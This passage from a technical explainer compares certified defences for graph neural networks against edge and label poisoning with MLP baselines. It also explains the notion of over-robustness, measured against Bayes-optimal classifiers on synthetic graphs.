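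The main comparisons for AGNNCert are with other certificates, not with an MLP. At the default settings, its vote had a clean accuracy of 68% to 70% on Cora-ML and 81% to 82% on Pubmed, while the MLPs in the table above had 74.0% and 73.1%. The data splits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AGNNCert may beat an MLP on Pubmed and not on Cora-ML.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGNNCert, which covers poisoning by training a separate GNN on each subgraph. Like AGNNCert, it has two versions. The edge-centric version splits the graph by edges, as described above. The node-centric version, PGNNCert-N, replaces each edge with two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An attacker who injects a new node can then influence only one vote, however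 many edges the node has.

Under the node-centric split, an ordinary edge change can affect two subgraphs, because the two directions of a link may be in different ones. In AGNNCert, each of these subgraphs can change only the prediction for a different end of the link, so each node still loses at most one vote. In PGNNCert-N, both subgraphs are training data, so the change can alter two models and any node can lose two votes. A PGNNCert-N certificate for a budget of 25 therefore covers only 12 added or deleted edges.

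On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, Li and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 58.8% for PGNNCert-N at a budget of 25. When Metattack made 40 changes, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. However, Gosch and colleagues ran the published code on the same data splits and found that PGNNCert-N scored below an MLP on every graph they tested. By this standard, its certificates against edge changes are trivial, because edge changes cannot affect an MLP. PGNNCert-N also covers changes to node features, which can affect an MLP.

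### Filling the partitions with predicted edges and labels

Gosch and colleagues try to solve the sparsity problem with ST-GPA, short for self-training graph partition aggregation. For edge changes, each group goes through these steps:

1. Train a GNN on the group's few real edges and use it to predict the class of every node.
2. Add edges between the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently puts in the same class.
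3. Train a second GNN on the enlarged graph and let it vote.

The predicted edges come only from the group's own data, so one real edge change still affects only one vote. For label flips, ST-GPA first spreads each group's labels along the edges, then trains a GNN and adds its most confident predictions as labels. Both steps add 50 labels per class.

| Method | Attack | Models that vote | Edge certificate compared with an MLP |
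|---|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert | Evasion | One GNN on many subgraphs | Not compared directly |
| PGNNCert-N | Poisoning | One GNN per subgraph | Below on every graph tested |
| ST-GPA | Poisoning, including label flips | One GNN per group, with predicted edges or labels | Above on Cora-ML and Pubmed at smaller budgets |

With 800 groups, ST-GPA kept certified accuracy above the MLP's for a range of budgets on Cora-ML and Pubmed. Clean accuracy was around 76% for the edge ensembles and between 68% and 74% for the MLPs, depending on the graph. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a certificate could improve on the MLP by only about two to eight points.

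It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from the real graph. Gosch and colleagues usually add more edges to each group than the original graph had. On Cora-ML, that means about ten real edges and more than 8,000 predicted ones. Their baseline is an MLP without self-training. A stricter baseline would apply the same steps without any real edges, which would also make it immune to edge changes. If it did as well as ST-GPA, the gain would come from self-training rather than the citation links.

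A gap also remains between certified and attacked accuracy. A transfer attack computed on a GCN barely reduced the accuracy of the ensemble of 800 models. Gosch and colleagues attribute this partly to the attack not being designed for the ensemble, and say that nobody yet knows how to compute gradients through so many separately trained models.

An MLP isn't immune to label flips, so its accuracy is no longer a guaranteed minimum. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 10% of the labels flipped, ST-GPA had a certified accuracy of 36.2%, compared with 32.6% for the exact label certificate. The two certificates apply to different classifiers, so the lower figure is consistent with the label certificate being exact. ST-GPA also depends on homophily. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

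### Graphs on which the best answer is known

The MLP shows that a model can be perfectly stable by ignoring useful information. To measure how much of a GNN's stability comes from doing the same, we need to know when an edge change should alter the prediction. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate the most likely class of every node before and after each change.

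Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they have the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about as many links of each kind per node as in Cora. The features come from two bell curves whose centres are K standard deviations apart. The features alone identify the class of 59% of nodes at K = 0.5 and 99% at K = 5. The experiments add new nodes to the graph and attack each new node's links.

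The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, adds up the evidence from features and links. With classes of equal size, its log-odds for a node's original class are approximately

$$F + 1.44\,(s - d)$$

where F is the evidence from the features, s is the number of neighbours in the original class, and d is the number in the other class. Take a node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, at K = 1.5. Its features contribute 1.1 on average, so the total is 4.0. Each false link to the other class subtracts 1.44, and the third one makes the total negative. From then on, the other class is more likely given the graph and the features.

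The next table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker adds links to the other class.

| Added links | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| As many as the node has | 60.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Two more than the node has | 100 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

In Zhu et al.'s experiments, Nettack can make one change for each of a node's existing links. At K = 1.5, that budget is enough to change the best answer for about half of the nodes. Even adding two links, the most that the usual smoothing settings can certify, changes it for a fifth of them.

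### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it agrees with the Bayes classifier on the clean graph but keeps its prediction after a change that alters the Bayes classifier's prediction. An adversarial example is the opposite case, in which the model's prediction changes but the Bayes classifier's does not.

To measure over-robustness, they count how many changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of links, and average over the nodes. This gives the usual robustness R(f). They then count again, but stop at each node when the best answer changes, which gives R(f, g), where g is the Bayes classifier. Over-robustness is the share of the usual score that disappears:

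$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Two hypothetical models show how this can change a ranking. They classify two nodes with four links each. The budget allows four changes, and the third change alters the best answer for both nodes.

| Model | Changes withstood at node 1 | Changes withstood at node 2 | R(f) | R(f, g) | Over-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 40% |
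| B | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A ranks first by the usual score, but B withstands exactly the changes it should. Tighter bounds can't remove this disagreement, because A would still rank first under an exact certificate, with an average certified radius of 2.5 to B's 2.

The measured over-robustness depends on the attack. A deliberately weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. Such links affect a GNN less than other links do, but they affect the Bayes classifier just as much. The table gives over-robustness in percent when the budget equals the target's number of links. Label propagation spreads known labels along links and uses no node features. The last row shows the results when label propagation is also applied to the GCN's predictions.

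| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 1.5 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 19.8 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 19.6 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Label propagation | 13.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Under the weak attack, the GNNs are nearly as over-robust as the MLP. Nettack finds more harmful links, so it usually changes a GCN's prediction before the best answer changes, and the measured over-robustness is low. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some links and not sensitive enough to others.

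The effect on rankings also depends on the attack. Under DICE, which here links the target to random nodes of the other class, label propagation always came last by the usual score. When Gosch and colleagues stopped counting once the best answer changed, label propagation came first for K up to 0.5 and was competitive at K = 1. Under Nettack, only models with very similar scores changed places, and under GR-BCD, which attacks each model directly, the rankings were consistent. Strong attacks therefore give a fairly good ranking even if nobody knows the best answers.

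Unlike an attack, a certificate covers every change within its budget, including those that alter the best answer, so the largest certified radii may reflect over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues didn't test certificates, but their measure suggests that increases in certified radius matter less beyond a node's number of links.

They also prove that the Bayes classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples when it serves as its own reference, so the most accurate model is also ideally robust in this sense. But robustness alone can't identify a good model, even with over-robustness included. A model that always gives the opposite of the best answer also has no examples of either kind, because both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

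### Whether the extra stability is a fault

A defender of certificates can reply that they are meant to guarantee a stable prediction, not a correct one. False citations don't change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who adds fake friendships is still a fraudster. In such cases, keeping the original prediction is right however many false links the attacker adds. The Bayes classifier is the best one for graphs that nobody has tampered with, but it treats false links as real evidence.

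The reply is convincing when an attacker disguises a node by changing its links. It is weaker if the links change for legitimate reasons, or if the node itself has changed. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account and tries to stay undetected. The new connections are evidence of the takeover, and a model that ignores them misses the takeover.

The numbers also depend on how the synthetic graphs are generated. There are only two classes, and given the classes, links form independently of each other and of the nodes' features. At K = 5, where the features almost determine the class, over-robustness is 1.3% or less for every model under the weak attack. The graphs also lack the few very well-connected nodes found in many real networks, but a second generator that produces such nodes gave comparable results.

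For real graphs, nobody knows the best possible classifier, so the evidence of over-robustness is indirect. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked papers to similar papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with only one link, the GCN withstood a median of more than ten added links. They suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but the papers' words may have been good evidence for the original class.

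Applying label propagation to the GCN's predictions greatly reduced this extreme stability and left accuracy about the same. But label propagation alone needs many known labels. It reached 85.4% accuracy on Cora when nearly all the other nodes had labels, but only 13.0% with 20 training labels per class, which is no better than guessing among seven classes.
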